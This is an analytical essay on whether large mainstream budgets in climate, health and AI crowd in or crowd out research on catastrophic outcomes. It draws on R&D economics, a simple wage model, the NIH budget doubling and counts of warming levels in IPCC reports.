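# Does mainstream funding of a cause crowd out or crowd in research on its worst cases?

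## What the question asks and how to measure an answer

Economists speak of *crowding out* when new spending from one source reduces spending from another, and of *crowding in* when the other spending increases. They usually study these effects between governments and firms. A state research grant, for example, may encourage a company to do more research of its own, or it may pay for work the company would have done anyway. A similar question arises inside any cause with a very large budget. Most of the money for climate change, public health or artificial intelligence (AI) goes to problems that people expect or already have. A small part of the research in each field concerns the worst that could happen, such as the collapse of societies under extreme warming or the loss of control over an advanced AI system. The large budgets may bring people and equipment to that research or draw them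 away from it.

Growth in a field's total funding doesn't show whether that funding increased or reduced research on the field's worst cases. In 2022 governments, companies and households put about $1.6 trillion into cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, according to *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026). The same year, *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) called the possibility that climate change might end in worldwide societal collapse or human extinction a "dangerously underexplored" topic. Mainstream funding may have drawn scientists away from the worst cases, but it also paid for the climate models that any study of extreme warming relies on, and without those models there might have been even less research on the worst cases.

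Research on the worst cases of AI has grown along with investment in AI, but this doesn't show whether the investment crowded that research in or out. Conferences accepted 34 papers on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a 38-fold increase, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026). Perhaps the investment paid for the growth. Perhaps the chatbots that attracted investors also alarmed researchers, who would have written the papers anyway. High salaries for building AI may also have kept the number of safety papers well below what it would otherwise have been.

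### The comparison behind the terms

*Tail-risk research*, or worst-case research, is research on outcomes that would be catastrophic but are unlikely, or are thought to be. The definition includes outcomes that are only thought to be unlikely because some people study them on the suspicion that the usual probability estimates are too low. Kemp and colleagues' agenda for climate change, for example, covers the potential for mass extinctions, the mechanisms that could kill or sicken people on a very large scale, the vulnerability of societies to chains of crises such as war and financial failure, and ways of combining this evidence into one assessment. The nearest counterpart in AI is research on *catastrophic misalignment*, in which an advanced system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, with disastrous results.

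*Mainstream funding* is the bulk of the money spent on a cause. It goes to expected or everyday problems and to deployment (building and installing things). It crowds in tail-risk research if an increase in funding leads to more of that research than there would otherwise have been, and crowds it out if the increase leads to less.

Whether mainstream funding crowds worst-case research out or in depends on how much of that research there would have been with a smaller mainstream budget, which nobody can observe. David, Hall and Toole (1999) faced the same problem in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, which surveys 35 years of statistical work on whether public research money displaces private research money. About thirty studies gave conflicting answers. A simple count leaned towards the view that public money encourages private research, but the three economists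 did not treat this as conclusive. Their main complaint was that investigators had not made clear what they were comparing more public money with. They also warned about hidden factors that move both kinds of spending at once. If a discovery makes a subject look promising, governments and firms may both spend more on it, and the two budgets will rise together even if neither affects the other. For the same reason, growth in worst-case research alongside mainstream budgets does not show that one caused the other.

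### Level, share and composition

The *level* of tail-risk research is the amount of it, measured in money, people or papers. Its *share* is its fraction of the field, and its *composition* is the mix of questions it covers.

The level of funding for worst-case research can rise while its share of a field's spending falls. Suppose a field spends $100 million a year, including $5 million on worst cases. Ten years later it spends $1 billion, including $20 million on worst cases. The level has quadrupled, but the share has fallen from 5 per cent to 2. The share falls whenever worst-case work receives a smaller fraction of the new money than it had of the old. Here it received $15 million of the extra $900 million, or 1.7 per cent.

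The example so far doesn't show crowding in either direction, because it leaves out what would have happened if the mainstream had stayed small. If a few foundations would have raised the worst-case budget to $12 million a year on their own, the boom added $8 million a year and crowded worst-case research in, even though its share of funding collapsed. But if worried scientists, with no well-paid mainstream projects to join, would have built a programme of $30 million a year, the boom reduced worst-case funding by $10 million a year and crowded the research out, even though its budget quadrupled.

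The mix of topics can also change as funding grows. If half of the original $5 million paid for work on famine and war, and all of the later $20 million pays for the physics of extreme heat because mainstream instruments happen to suit it, then the budget has quadrupled but no longer funds any research on famine and war.

Real counts also show that the number of papers on a topic can rise while its share of the field barely changes. In the tally in *Whose Safety?*, papers on AI ethics, which include work on racial harm, rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, but stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of all accepted papers. To illustrate the mix of topics, the four machine-learning venues that publish most safety research carried 30 papers focused on race among 3,307 on safety and ethics. *Brainrot* (2026), which covers a different set of conferences, reports more than 2,000 safety papers for 2025,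 about 12 per cent of the total, up from roughly 600, or 9 per cent, in 2022. The largest topic among them was "information hazards", which usually covers models leaking private or dangerous information. The two tallies differ widely for 2025, presumably because they define "safety" differently. Neither total measures research on catastrophic misalignment, which could in principle stagnate while either total rises.

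Spending can be a misleading measure of the level of worst-case research. In their discussion of tax credits for research, David and colleagues point out that extra demand can push up the price of researchers and equipment when these are in short supply. Companies then spend as much as before or more, but get less research for it. The budget for worst-case work can therefore rise while the number of people doing it falls.

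### Deployment money and research money

The largest funding totals mostly cover spending other than research. Global climate finance passed $2 trillion for the first time in 2024, according to Climate Policy Initiative (2026), a research organisation that tracks such investment. Its preliminary estimate for 2025 is about $2.1 trillion. Of the 2024 total, Abraham and colleagues assign $954 billion to energy systems, $497 billion to transport and $364 billion to buildings and infrastructure. Households alone spent more than $330 billion, on things like electric cars, heat pumps and rooftop solar panels. The accounting rules in Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025) exclude private research and development. This is sensible, because a manufacturer recovers the cost of developing a turbine in the turbine's price, so including both would count the same money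 twice. But it makes the $2 trillion total a very poor guide to how much anyone spends on climate research of any kind.

AI's headline number has a similar character. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the plans of five companies for capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) in 2026 and arrives at as much as $828 billion:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
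|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI | up to $88 billion |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a commentator's running tally, puts the first four companies' planned spending at $720–740 billion, which agrees with these figures. The four had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. The money buys data centres, chips and other infrastructure. The totals cover each whole company, so they also include some spending with little connection to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

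Even a laboratory's chips are only partly for research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute, the computing power it uses to train, study and run AI systems, among capability research (which makes the systems more powerful), safety research and service to customers. At any given moment, an extra percentage point for safety has to come from one of the other two, but the total grows over time. In the paper's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 per cent for safety buys twice as much compute after half a year.

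The ratio of a large budget to a small one is almost useless as evidence of displacement, because a ratio of 1,000 to 1 could arise whether the large budget had tripled the small one or halved it. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter on an internet forum, puts spending on AI capabilities at 1,000 times spending on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), and uses the gap to argue for more alignment funding. The ratio is of some use in that argument, since an extra dollar may well achieve more in a small field than in a crowded one.

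The denominators are also uncertain. When Abraham and colleagues revised the data and methods behind the climate total, the figure for 2019 rose from about $900 billion to about $1,000 billion. That increase is many times larger than any plausible budget for research on catastrophic warming, and it would have cut the ratio by a tenth even if the amount of research had stayed the same.

A more useful quantity is the *spillover share*, the fraction of mainstream money that ends up paying for tail-risk research. Even a tiny share can matter a great deal, since 0.1 per cent of $828 billion is $828 million, which would transform most research fields. The effect of mainstream funding also depends on which inputs are scarce. A bank loan for a wind farm takes nothing from a scientist who studies ice-sheet collapse, so most climate finance does not compete with worst-case research. AI safety researchers,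 however, need the same chips, and often the same engineers, as the people who build AI products. Deployment money in AI can therefore displace or equip research far more directly than deployment money in climate can.

### Two kinds of mainstream in AI

Climate also differs from AI in that climate finance mostly reduces the hazard, and this affects every comparison between the two. About 95 per cent of the 2024 total, $1,907 billion, went to mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or enlarging the forests and other sinks that absorb them. Another $64 billion went to adaptation, which limits the damage, and the rest served both purposes. Even if this money had drawn every scientist away from studying extreme warming, it would still have made extreme warming less likely.

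Many researchers believe that investment in AI capabilities creates the hazard. One is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports Russell's view that unregulated competition between AI companies could end in human extinction. Russell thinks the heads of the main companies would like to stop, but none can do so alone because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive. The industry expects the same race to bring great advances in medicine and productivity. Governments have not generally adopted Russell's view either. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025), policymakers tend to dismiss such fears as speculative, and the 2025 AI summit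 in Paris moved away from them after two years of international meetings focused on safety.

If Russell is right, crowding in does not by itself make people safer. Suppose each dollar of capability investment brings a cent of additional safety research. This counts as crowding in, but people are safer only if the cent of research removes more danger than the dollar of investment adds. Climate finance, by contrast, could crowd out some worst-case research and still leave the world better protected. The counterfactual is also stranger for AI, because a world with a much smaller capability budget would have less safety research and also less danger.

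In AI, "mainstream" can refer to *capability investment* or to *everyday safety work*, which means making AI products behave acceptably and studying the harm they already do, from discrimination to leaks of personal data. Everyday safety work mostly reduces hazards other than catastrophic misalignment. It competes with worst-case research for places at conferences and the attention of safety teams, whereas capability investment competes for engineers and compute, so worst-case research may gain from one and lose to the other in the same year. Not everyone agrees on which research is mainstream. *Whose Safety?* treats AI safety as the favoured field, with 97 per cent of AI safety papers at mainstream venues, and reports that research on racial harm has not shared in the growth.

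### How mainstream money can act

Mainstream funding can affect worst-case research by paying for more researchers, sometimes through donors whom the boom has made rich, but where trained people are scarce it may only raise their salaries and move them between projects. It also influences what researchers choose to study, because grants, careers and official reports favour certain questions, usually those about the outcomes policymakers expect. Worst-case researchers can later use some of what the money buys, such as climate models, laboratories and specialist training, at little extra cost. A well-funded mainstream can also shut out a worst-case topic, as many scientists and campaigners have tried to do with solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) for fear that it would weaken support for the main programme. A funder can also use a *set-aside*, a rule that reserves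 a share of the budget for a stated purpose, so that worst-case funding grows whenever the total does.

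## Budgets and wages: when new money adds research and when it only moves it

If a government triples its spending on flood defences, some of the money may reach an institute that also models the collapse of ice sheets, and the institute may use it to hire another ice-sheet modeller. Or the institute may move its existing modellers onto flood maps, because flood maps now have funding. In that case the new money has only replaced one kind of research with another. Hydrologists across the country can also ask for higher pay, so a foundation with a fixed sum to spend on extreme scenarios can hire fewer of them.

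### A simple model

Let M be the mainstream budget, s the spillover share, E the money for worst-case research that comes from independent sources such as foundations, and w the yearly cost of one researcher. If all the money goes on researchers, and worst-case and mainstream projects pay the same, the number of worst-case researchers is

N = (sM + E) / w

Now raise M by 1 per cent. Only the sM part of the numerator responds, so the money for worst-case research grows by sM/(sM + E) per cent. The cost of a researcher grows too, by a percentage that economists call the elasticity of w with respect to M, written here as ε. N rises only if

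sM / (sM + E) > ε

The left-hand side is the fraction of worst-case funding that comes from the mainstream budget. So a boom tends to help worst-case researchers funded mostly by mainstream grants and hurt those funded by separate donations, unless pay hardly rises.

In one example, the mainstream budget doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the wage w rises from 1 to 1.25, and worst-case funding from other sources, E, stays at 10. With a spillover share of 1 per cent, mainstream money for worst-case work rises from 10 to 20. The number of worst-case researchers, N, then rises from 20/1 = 20 to 30/1.25 = 24, so the boom crowds in worst-case research. But the number of mainstream researchers grows much faster, from about 1,000 to about 1,600, so the ratio of worst-case to mainstream researchers falls from about 2.0 per cent to 1.5. With a spillover share of 0.1 per cent, N falls from 11/1 = 11 to 12/1.25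 = 9.6, so the boom crowds out worst-case research even though funding for it rises by 9 per cent. The break-even spillover share in this example is a third of 1 per cent.

How much pay rises depends on how easily people can join the field. Let η be the percentage increase in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1 per cent. If the mainstream budget makes up nearly all of the field's payroll, a 1 per cent rise in pay goes with a payroll about 1 + η per cent larger, because there are more researchers and each is paid more. So ε = 1/(1 + η). If nobody new can join (η = 0), all of the extra money goes into pay, and N falls whenever independent donors supply any of the funding. In the example above, η is about 2.

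The model leaves out a lot. Donors may give less when a field looks well funded, or they may give more, as in AI, where some donors owe their wealth to the boom. The spillover share that matters here is that of new money, which may differ from that of old money. Some people will also take lower pay to work on a danger they care about, in which case salaries in worst-case research rise by less than w and the squeeze is milder.

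### Whether public money replaces private money

In the work below, economists have measured how government research money affects the research that companies pay for themselves, but they have not estimated s or E for worst-case research. David and colleagues left the question of that effect open in 1999. Becker's (2015) survey, *Public R&D policies and private R&D investment*, found that earlier studies often reported crowding out, whereas more recent ones typically found that subsidies stimulate private research and development (R&D).

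The newest review, by Fornaro (2026) in *The impact of R&D policies*, covers about twenty years of studies and reaches the same view. It also gives some idea of how firm that view is. In a 2014 survey by Zúñiga-Vicente and colleagues, about 60 per cent of studies supported crowding in, while many of the others found crowding out or no clear effect. Dimos and Pugh pooled 52 studies in 2016 and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results. They could still reject crowding out, but found only a small increase in private research.

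The hidden factors that David and colleagues warned about can bias estimates in either direction. Subsidies look better than they are if governments back industries that are already thriving, and worse if they prop up struggling ones. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, avoided this problem by using military research. Defence budgets rise and fall with wars, terrorist attacks and elections, and a change in the total affects aerospace a lot and textiles hardly at all. The economists predicted each industry's defence funding from the national total and the industry's usual share of it, then used only the changes in public funding that tracked this prediction, a technique called instrumental variables.

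In data on 26 industries in 26 countries between 1987 and 2009, 10 per cent more public research money led to 5 or 6 per cent more privately funded research the following year. In American aerospace, about $3 billion of defence research in 2002 brought in an estimated $1.9 billion more from the companies. Military purchases that involved no research did not have this effect, which counts against the idea that companies were simply preparing for larger orders of aircraft. The estimated percentage increase is smaller for individual French firms. A firm with 10 per cent more subsidy spent 1.2 per cent more of its own money on research, or about €0.85 for each extra euro of subsidy, but the margin of error includes no effect at all.

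Even the firmer of these results is hard to carry over to the model. Moretti and colleagues give three reasons why public money might draw in private money. It can pay for laboratories and training that a firm then uses for its own projects, it can produce knowledge that other firms build on, and it can help firms that have trouble borrowing. The last two work mainly because the firm expects to sell something. Firms don't expect a better estimate of how societies collapse to bring in much revenue, so a company that receives a climate grant has little reason to add its own money to that research. Shared laboratories and training can still help a worst-case project, whether or not it earns anything.

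The French estimates have another weakness, which biases them towards finding crowding in. Moretti and colleagues compare firms over time and control for changes that affect every firm in a given year. If defence money raises the pay of all engineers, it also hurts firms without subsidies, but the estimates treat that loss as part of the year's general conditions. The subsidised firms may even look better as a result, because they are compared with competitors who can no longer afford as many engineers. An independent funder of worst-case research is in the same position as those competitors if mainstream funding raises researchers' pay.

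Firms also favour some kinds of research over others. David and colleagues expected tax credits to favour projects that pay off soon, because a firm can only use the credit against its profits. Fornaro describes a 2024 study of California's tax credit by Balsmeier and colleagues, who found that firms took out more patents but mostly in technologies they already knew. A public programme with its own research agenda can increase work on a neglected subject. In a 2025 study that Fornaro also describes, Akerman and colleagues found that when Brazil set up public centres for agricultural research from the 1970s onwards, research on Brazilian soils and crops increased and other institutions did not cut back. This is probably the most encouraging of these results for worst-case research, because the subject was neglected, but the government chose it on purpose.

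### Displacement inside energy companies

Popp and Newell (2009), in *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, come closer to testing whether one kind of research in a field pushes out another. They studied whether climate policies that increased energy research would reduce research on other things. They first looked at whole industries and found no sign that a rise in energy research took money from industries that did little of it. For industries that did a lot, the estimates were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

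Popp and Newell then turned to patents, since companies rarely publish their research budgets by subject. Among 31 firms working on alternative energy, including oil refiners researching solar power or how to turn coal into liquid fuel, each additional energy patent was associated with about one fewer patent on something else. They found no displacement among 13 car makers. They suggest that size may explain the difference. Car makers are larger and have less trouble financing every project they think worthwhile, whereas a firm short of cash has to drop one project to start another.

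This evidence is weaker than its one-for-one ratio suggests. The estimate for alternative-energy firms was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis, and the instruments were weak, meaning that they predicted the changes in patenting poorly. The estimate for car makers rests on only 254 observations, and Popp and Newell say they have less confidence in it. They cite some support from a 2003 survey of Austrian firms by Roediger-Schluga, in which most firms had cancelled or postponed other research to meet new rules on air pollution.

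The kind of research the energy firms gave up matters as much as the amount. At 12 refining companies, the share of patents in alternative energy tended to be larger in years when the share in refining was smaller, with a correlation of −0.70. Some negative correlation is expected because shares must add up to 100 per cent, but the correlation between the alternative-energy and pollution-control shares was only −0.39. Popp, writing later about the policy lessons, saw the displacement as good news because the refiners were cutting back on research that would have produced more fossil fuel. The firms were simply responding to prices, which made alternatives to oil more attractive in the 1970s.

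Worst-case research never has a price like this in its favour. Judging by these results, displacement may happen mostly inside organisations with limited budgets. If so, the worst-case projects most at risk are those that share an employer with a growing mainstream programme. A separate institute with its own grant would be safer from displacement, though it would still have to pay the going rate for staff.

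### How much of the money goes into pay

Most research spending is salaries. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that a good part of any increase in government funding therefore goes into higher wages, because the number of trained scientists cannot grow quickly. Using American survey data, he found that federal research spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, most of all for people whose skills the military wanted, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. The newspaper column *rerouting the pork barrel* reports from the same work that mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, but mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. So pay seems to have followed the defence money and not just the general state of the economy.

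Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. He also concluded that government funding directly crowds out private invention, because firms that receive no federal money must pay the higher wages too. The division by w in the model represents the same mechanism, with private firms in place of independent donors.

Goolsbee's percentages give a rough guide to ε. If the true increase in research is the measured increase divided by 1.3 to 1.5, then 23 to 33 per cent of the extra spending went into higher prices, and ε is around 0.2 to 0.3. The pay rise in the worked example is at the upper end of this range. The conversion is crude, because Goolsbee was correcting estimates of policy effectiveness and did not publish this elasticity.

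Later work points to a somewhat smaller effect. Wolff and Reinthaler (2008), in *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, compared research spending with research employment across a group of rich countries. Subsidies raised both, but spending by companies rose about 20 per cent more than employment, which they take as a sign of higher pay. In the working-paper version, the gap is 20 to 30 per cent. If employment rises by 10 per cent and spending by 12 or 13, about a fifth of the extra money goes into pay, so ε is about 0.2. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch tax scheme that covered part of the wages of research staff between 1997 and 2004. A 1 per cent increase in the covered fraction raised those wages by 0.2 per cent at first and 0.24 per cent in the long run. This elasticity measures the response to one firm's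 tax support, not to a whole field's budget, so it cannot be used directly in the model, but it shows that some of the support reached employees.

Moretti and colleagues also found simple correlations between public money and a large increase in research jobs, and a smaller increase in research salaries. They took this as a sign that researchers can move in from other industries or from abroad, but most of their estimates using the defence instrument were too imprecise to confirm it.

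If they are right about the movement, the news is better for the industry that receives the money and possibly worse for others, because each researcher who changes industries is a loss to the one they leave. Suppose the defence laboratories had attracted their extra physicists from a small group studying nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause). The estimates for the defence industry would have shown a healthy supply of staff with only modest pay rises, but would not have recorded the loss of the group. Low wage growth in a booming field is therefore reassuring only if the new people come from somewhere other than worst-case research.

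With ε between 0.2 and 0.3, the mainstream in the model has to supply more than about a fifth to a third of the money for worst-case research before a small increase in its budget raises the number of people doing it. Below that, higher pay outweighs the extra grants. For most causes nobody knows this share, and it may well differ between topics within a cause.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

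The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. This doubling is one of the clearest examples of a sudden boom in research funding. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, studied how it affected the labour market for scientists, because Congress was then considering doing the same for physics.

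The NIH budget grew by 76 per cent after adjusting for consumer prices, and by 66 per cent after adjusting for a biomedical research price index that includes scientists' pay. Research costs therefore rose about 6 per cent relative to consumer prices, or roughly 0.1 per cent for each 1 per cent of real growth in the budget. This is well below the figures derived from Goolsbee's work. It probably understates the pressure on pay, because the NIH is not the only employer of biologists, so total demand for them rose by less than 76 per cent. But part of the 6 per cent may be an ordinary trend that would have continued without the boom.

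Pay stayed down partly because so many young people were available. Laboratories met the extra demand mainly with postdocs, who are recent PhDs on temporary contracts. Much of the increase came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also trained abroad. The number of senior scientists leading their own projects barely changed. So only the supply of junior biologists was elastic, which a single η for the whole field does not capture. This difference could matter especially for small worst-case fields, which often depend on a few experienced people to supervise the rest.

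After 2003 the NIH budget stopped growing and then fell behind inflation, and by 2007 it was worth 6.6 per cent less than in 2004. The success rate among applicants who had never had an NIH grant fell from 20.5 per cent in 2003 to 14.7 per cent in 2006, and among previous grant-holders it fell from 35.1 to 23.6 per cent. Freeman and Van Reenen explain these problems using a model that economists apply to investment in machinery. In this model, the number of scientists each year equals last year's number, minus those who leave, plus new recruits. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and loses 5 per cent a year, so that 50 recruits keep it steady. To reach 1,500 in five years it needs 150 recruits in the first year and 170 in the fifth, but after that it needs only 75 a year to stay the same size. Students who started training during the boom then face fewer than half as many openings as there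 were in the fifth year.

They add that the costs of expansion, such as setting up laboratories and hiring staff, tend to rise faster than the size of the expansion, so building five laboratories at once causes more than five times as much disruption as building one. Both arguments favour slow and steady growth. The American space programme of the 1960s, which cost about 0.7 per cent of national income, may be an example of the same waste. Fornaro reports a 2025 estimate by Kantor and Whalley that each dollar spent on it raised economic output by about 40 cents.

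A slump has two opposite effects on worst-case research. Projects that relied on spillovers lose their money, while independent funders find more trained people looking for work, perhaps at lower pay. In the model, a fall in M can raise N when E is large and sM is small, provided E does not fall too. But projects that lose public funding may struggle to replace it. A study of American universities by Babina and colleagues, also in Fornaro's review, found that after large cuts in federal grants, researchers published less and patented more, probably because they shifted towards private funders. Worst-case researchers would find that shift hard because they have little to patent.

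It is hard to show that the doubling produced more science. Freeman and Van Reenen report that the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at about the same steady rate after 1999, and that researchers who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 published only slightly more than those who narrowly missed one. They accept that output might have been lower without the boom. In energy research, by contrast, Popp (2015), in *Using Scientific Publications to Evaluate Government R&D Spending*, estimated that an extra $1 million of public money leads to one or two extra papers on alternative energy, with delays of up to ten years. Larger increases did not reduce the number of papers per dollar, but some evidence suggested that the additional papers were cited less. Because of these delays, anyone who counts worst-case papers a few years into a boom may be counting the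 results of decisions made before it started.

### The short run and the long run

Goolsbee's argument depends on the number of scientists being fixed, which it is not over a decade or two. Freeman and Van Reenen expect higher pay to attract more talent into science eventually, and they think migration has sped up this adjustment. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied changes in the research budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War and found that more non-defence research money leads in the long run to more innovation and higher business productivity. According to Fornaro, the productivity gain takes more than eight years to appear, and the number of researchers also rises.

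In the same worked example, where the mainstream budget doubles and E stays at 10, the answer depends on η. Before the boom there are 20 worst-case researchers if the spillover share is 1 per cent, and 11 if it is 0.1 per cent.

| η (how readily pay attracts researchers) | Pay after the budget doubles | Worst-case researchers, s = 1% | Worst-case researchers, s = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 18.9 | 7.6 |
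| 2 | 1.26 | 23.8 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 26.1 | 10.4 |

If η is about 0.5 in the first years of a boom and about 4 after universities have trained more people, worst-case research in a field with a spillover share of 1 per cent shrinks a little and then grows well past its old size. The same boom would look like crowding out after two years and crowding in after fifteen. With a share of 0.1 per cent, worst-case research recovers only partly, and η has to reach about 7 for it to regain its old size. These values of η are illustrations, not estimates. A government could also raise the supply of researchers directly by paying for training instead of projects, an option central to Romer's (2001) *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*.

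Waiting for more scientists to be trained helps less when the research is urgent. If a field expects its worst case within ten years, scientists who finish their training in the eleventh year can contribute little.

### What it costs to make a scientist change subject

So far the model has assumed that any employer in the field can hire any researcher at the going rate. In practice, people who have spent ten years studying clouds do not easily switch to famine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured this using the NIH's targeted calls, in which the agency sets aside money for a topic and invites scientists to apply. He looked at how the decision to apply depended on the money offered and on how close the topic was to the scientist's earlier work.

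Money made a difference, but similarity to the topic mattered far more. According to the summary in the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation, which Myers describes as a "qualitatively small" change of direction, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of the 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). That implies usual funding of about a third of a million dollars a year.

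This result suggests that a funder who wants an established scientist to leave the mainstream topic for worst-case research may have to offer several times what the same project would cost with someone already in the field, which would make the relevant price much higher than w. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants seemed to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost. The same may not hold for a worst-case topic, because colleagues could see the move as a step away from serious science, whereas an NIH call comes with the agency's approval.

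Scientists' reluctance to change subjects also protects worst-case research. A scientist who has spent a career on nuclear winter or mass extinctions is as hard to move into mainstream research as a mainstream scientist is to move out of it, and a 25 per cent pay rise is small next to a fourfold increase in funds. Higher wages should therefore mainly affect people who have no subject yet, such as doctoral students and new postdocs. If so, established worst-case researchers stay through a boom, and the loss appears later, when they retire and fewer people have trained to replace them.

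## What gets studied: high-end warming in climate research

A crop scientist who would never retrain to study war or financial crises can still choose how much warming to assume in a crop model. That choice takes little effort compared with changing fields, so fairly small influences can decide it. When governments adopt a temperature target, officials want to know what the world would be like at the target and how to reach it. When climate modellers agree on a few common scenarios, researchers who use their results study those scenarios. Targets and scenarios can therefore change how much of a large research budget goes to *high-end warming* (about 3 °C or more above the pre-industrial temperature) without changing anyone's pay.

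Common scenarios matter so much because climate models take so much computing to run. Specialists in energy and economics first work out how emissions might develop. Modelling centres feed these emissions into climate models, and researchers who study crops, floods or health start from the resulting temperatures and rainfall. The centres coordinate through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which gives them all the same short list of scenarios so that they can compare results. In the sixth round, CMIP6, the list had four first-priority scenarios and four of lower priority, according to *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026). Most centres ran the first four, and other researchers used those runs far more than any others. Getting from the emissions data to the last climate runs took from 2015 to 2020,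 and many impact studies could only start after that. A fairly small group's choices in the mid-2010s therefore shaped what thousands of people studied in the early 2020s.

### Counting degrees in the IPCC reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. It publishes a full assessment every six to eight years and special reports in between. Each full assessment is split between three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions.

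In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) used these reports as a rough guide to which levels of warming scientists study. They counted every temperature in degrees Celsius in the fifth assessment, from 2013 and 2014, and in the special reports up to 2020. They then compared the counts with the probability of each level of warming if atmospheric carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million (ppm). They took the probabilities from a 2015 book by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman.

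Warming of 3 °C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but received just over 10 per cent of the mentions. Warming of 6 °C or more had a probability of 10 per cent and received under 1 per cent of mentions. The most likely single value, 3 °C, received less than 3 per cent, while 1.5 °C received more than half. Some of the 1.5 °C mentions came from a 2018 special report on that level of warming, which governments had requested at the 2015 Paris climate summit. Without that report, the gap was smaller but still large. The mentions matched the probabilities only if the team assumed a concentration of about 450 ppm, or 550 ppm without the special report, and the atmosphere already held more than 410 ppm.

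The 10 per cent chance of 6 °C applies only if the concentration reaches 700 ppm, so the overall chance is lower. Jehn and colleagues chose 700 ppm because many of the standard scenarios pass it by 2100. They also tried 550 ppm, roughly where the policies governments had announced by 2020 would lead, and found a smaller mismatch in the same direction. It isn't obvious that research should mention each level of warming in proportion to its probability. Damage grows faster than temperature, which is a reason to study high warming more than its probability suggests. But a government choosing between two targets has a good reason to fund detailed work on the difference between them.

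A 2022 follow-up by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, covered IPCC reports back to the first assessment in 1990. The first four assessments gave about equal space to temperatures above and below 2 °C, and mentions of more than 4 °C became slightly more common. In the fifth, the emphasis moved strongly to 2 °C. In the sixth, only 14 per cent of mentions were above 2 °C, and 49 per cent were of 1.5 °C (45 per cent without the special report on 1.5 °C).

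A program that counts temperatures also picks up many that are unrelated to global warming. The earlier study counted three mentions of 8 °C in the fifth assessment's volume on impacts, but one referred to local warming in the Arctic and another to the temperature that suits salmon. For the follow-up, the team checked 60 random mentions of each temperature by hand. Up to 4 °C, about 70 to 90 per cent referred to a change in the global average. Above 4 °C, only 10 to 40 per cent did, and many of these were about the distant past. If temperatures are the right thing to count, the true share of high-end warming is therefore lower than the raw count suggests.

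### Why the numbers moved down

Jehn and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for the shift. Lower expected emissions could account for some of it, but projections still put warming in 2100 between 2.1 and 3.9 °C, above the range that dominates the reports. Scientists had also narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but this made both very low and very high warming less likely. Report authors might also have turned to the middle of the century, when warming will be lower, but the team counted the years mentioned in the fourth, fifth and sixth assessments and found them similar.

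They concluded that the likely cause was the Paris Agreement, in which governments promised to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C. Governments formally adopted the 2 °C target at Cancún in 2010, and the next assessment shifted towards 2 °C. They added 1.5 °C in Paris in 2015, and the assessment after that shifted towards 1.5 °C. This timing is decent evidence that targets influence which temperatures get attention, though it doesn't show that anyone stopped studying higher ones.

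The 2021 study and Kemp and colleagues' *Climate Endgame* also blame the habits of climate science. IPCC authors have to reach consensus, which favours cautious statements. Scientists also tend to "err on the side of least drama", partly because well-funded campaigns have accused them of alarmism. These habits may well explain why high-end warming has never received much attention, but they don't explain the change over time well, because the first four assessments also required consensus and were more balanced. Kemp and colleagues also point to the difficulty of studying how one disaster leads to another.

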